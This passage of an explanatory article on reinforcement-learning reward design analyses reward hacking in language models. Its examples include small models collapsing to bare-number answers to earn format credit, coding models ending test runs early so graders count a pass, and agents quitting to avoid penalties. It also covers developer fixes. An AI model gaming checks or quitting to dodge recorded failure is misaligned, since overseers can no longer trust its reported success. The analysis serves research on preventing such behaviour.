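In the run the researchers describe, answers shrank drastically, some to as few as ten tokens. The reward for integers rose sharply, but correctness fell and the reward for tags didn't change. The model had moved towards answers that contained only digits.

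Worked solutions to maths problems almost always contain integers, so the integer reward must have depended on more than whether the text contained one. It may have required the extracted answer to contain only digits. A bare number would then reliably earn the reward, while a worked solution would earn it only if the program could find the final answer.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer plus 0.5 for the right form, and zero if the program can't find the answer. If worked solutions in the right form are correct 30% of the time, their expected reward is 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for a bare number written without reasoning. The bare number therefore earns more on average if the model gets the form right in less than 62.5% of its worked solutions.

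A model that learned to reason and format its answer properly would earn more than either, so the collapse wasn't optimal under these assumptions. But a small model can learn to output the bare number first because that is much easier. GRPO worsens the problem by magnifying small format credits in groups where every attempt fails.

The collapse probably affected some runs more than others. Across three runs, the model averaged 27.5% on GSM8K at the end of training, close to its score of 27.8% before training. Falcon3-1B, a larger model trained with the same rewards, fell from 32.9% to 10.9%. Le and colleagues report that it quickly learned to earn the format rewards but made no progress on correctness.

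Adding a length-based reward caused the opposite problem in the smaller model, which soon wrote maximum-length answers without improving on any of its rewards. Rewarding answers for resembling earlier correct solutions and differing from earlier failures worked better. With both rewards, the 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 33.7%, and none of the runs collapsed.

Total reward can hide this kind of failure. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) split the reward into its parts and found that credit for format and valid syntax rose quickly and then levelled off, while the part that depended on running the code remained the smallest and most erratic. Adding more terms raised the total mainly through the easy parts, though it also steadied training early on, when few programs worked. The study shows why a rising total is poor evidence that models are solving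 more tasks, though it doesn't show that the models gave up.

### Ending the tests early

Coding models can end a test run early in a way that the grader counts as a pass. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studies this behaviour in models trained with GRPO on difficult programming-contest problems. The researchers inspected 200 submissions that their criterion had labelled as this kind of cheating, and confirmed all 200. This shows that the label is reliable, but it doesn't measure how often the behaviour occurs.

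Here the exit earns as much as success, so e = R and

p* = (R + w)/(R + w) = 100%.

Ending the tests has a higher expected reward than any honest attempt that might fail. If success scores 1 and failure 0, a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem raises its expected reward from 0.05 to 1 by ending the tests. Unlike a refusal, this exit is also recorded as a success during training, so the recorded success rate rises as the model stops solving problems.

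### Closing the exits

Developers can discourage an unintended way of quitting by lowering its reward, as Cursor did for broken calls, or by removing the tasks that allow it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing tasks when new reward hacks appeared during a training run. The final run drew on nearly a million tasks, filtered from a broader pool. Once a task is removed, the model can no longer practice on it, as it could if developers repaired the grader instead.

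A developer can also set the reward for quitting below the reward for a genuine attempt that fails. *Customer-Agent* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about long shopping histories by writing code. The model receives −1 if it makes no working tool call. If it makes working calls but answers wrongly, it earns some credit for them, up to a cap. Giving up at once is therefore always worse than trying and failing. But the model can still give up after minimal effort, and it can earn more by making extra calls that don't help, though the cap limits this gain.

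### Overpaying the exit and charging for time

A living penalty makes quitting worthwhile because quitting avoids the remaining penalty, cL, which grows with the number of steps left. An excessive reward for exiting raises e + w, which doesn't depend on the number of steps left, so it can make quitting worthwhile even one step from the end.

The two mistakes also make quitting the better choice at different times. In the earlier 30-step task, the agent has a 25% chance of success and learns partway through whether its approach will work. Under the living penalty in the table, each step subtracts 0.01 from the score, success scores 1, and both failure and quitting score 0. Under the overpaid exit, steps carry no penalty, success scores 1, failure scores −1 and quitting scores 0.

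| Plan | Living penalty | Overpaid exit |
|---|---|---|
| Quit at once | 0 | 0 |
| Finish whatever happens | −0.05 | −0.50 |
| Learn at step 10, then quit if failing | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Learn at step 29, then quit if failing | −0.04 | +0.25 |

If the agent learns only at step 29 whether it is failing, the living penalty makes it best to quit at once. When the exit reward is too high, the agent does best to work until it knows it is failing, then quit before the grader can record the failure. Average episode length might hardly change, so a developer who looked only for short episodes could miss the problem. Cursor noticed the clarifying questions because it was tracking how often Composer made edits.

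Scoring quitting the same as failing removes the extra reward for quitting, but a per-step penalty can still favor it. If quitting and failing both score −1, success scores 1, and each of 30 remaining steps has a penalty of 0.01, quitting has the higher expected score whenever the chance of success is below p* = 0.3/2 = 15%.

Discarding attempts can make a living penalty worse, because it also cancels the penalties that the model has already incurred. In the earlier example with a penalty of 0.00002 per token, a model that had written 6,000 of the 10,000 tokens it needed had a p* of 8%. If quitting discarded the whole attempt and counted it as 0, the model would avoid the full penalty of 0.20, and p* would be 20%. A model with a 15% chance of success should therefore finish if the penalties already incurred still count, but quit if the attempt would be discarded.
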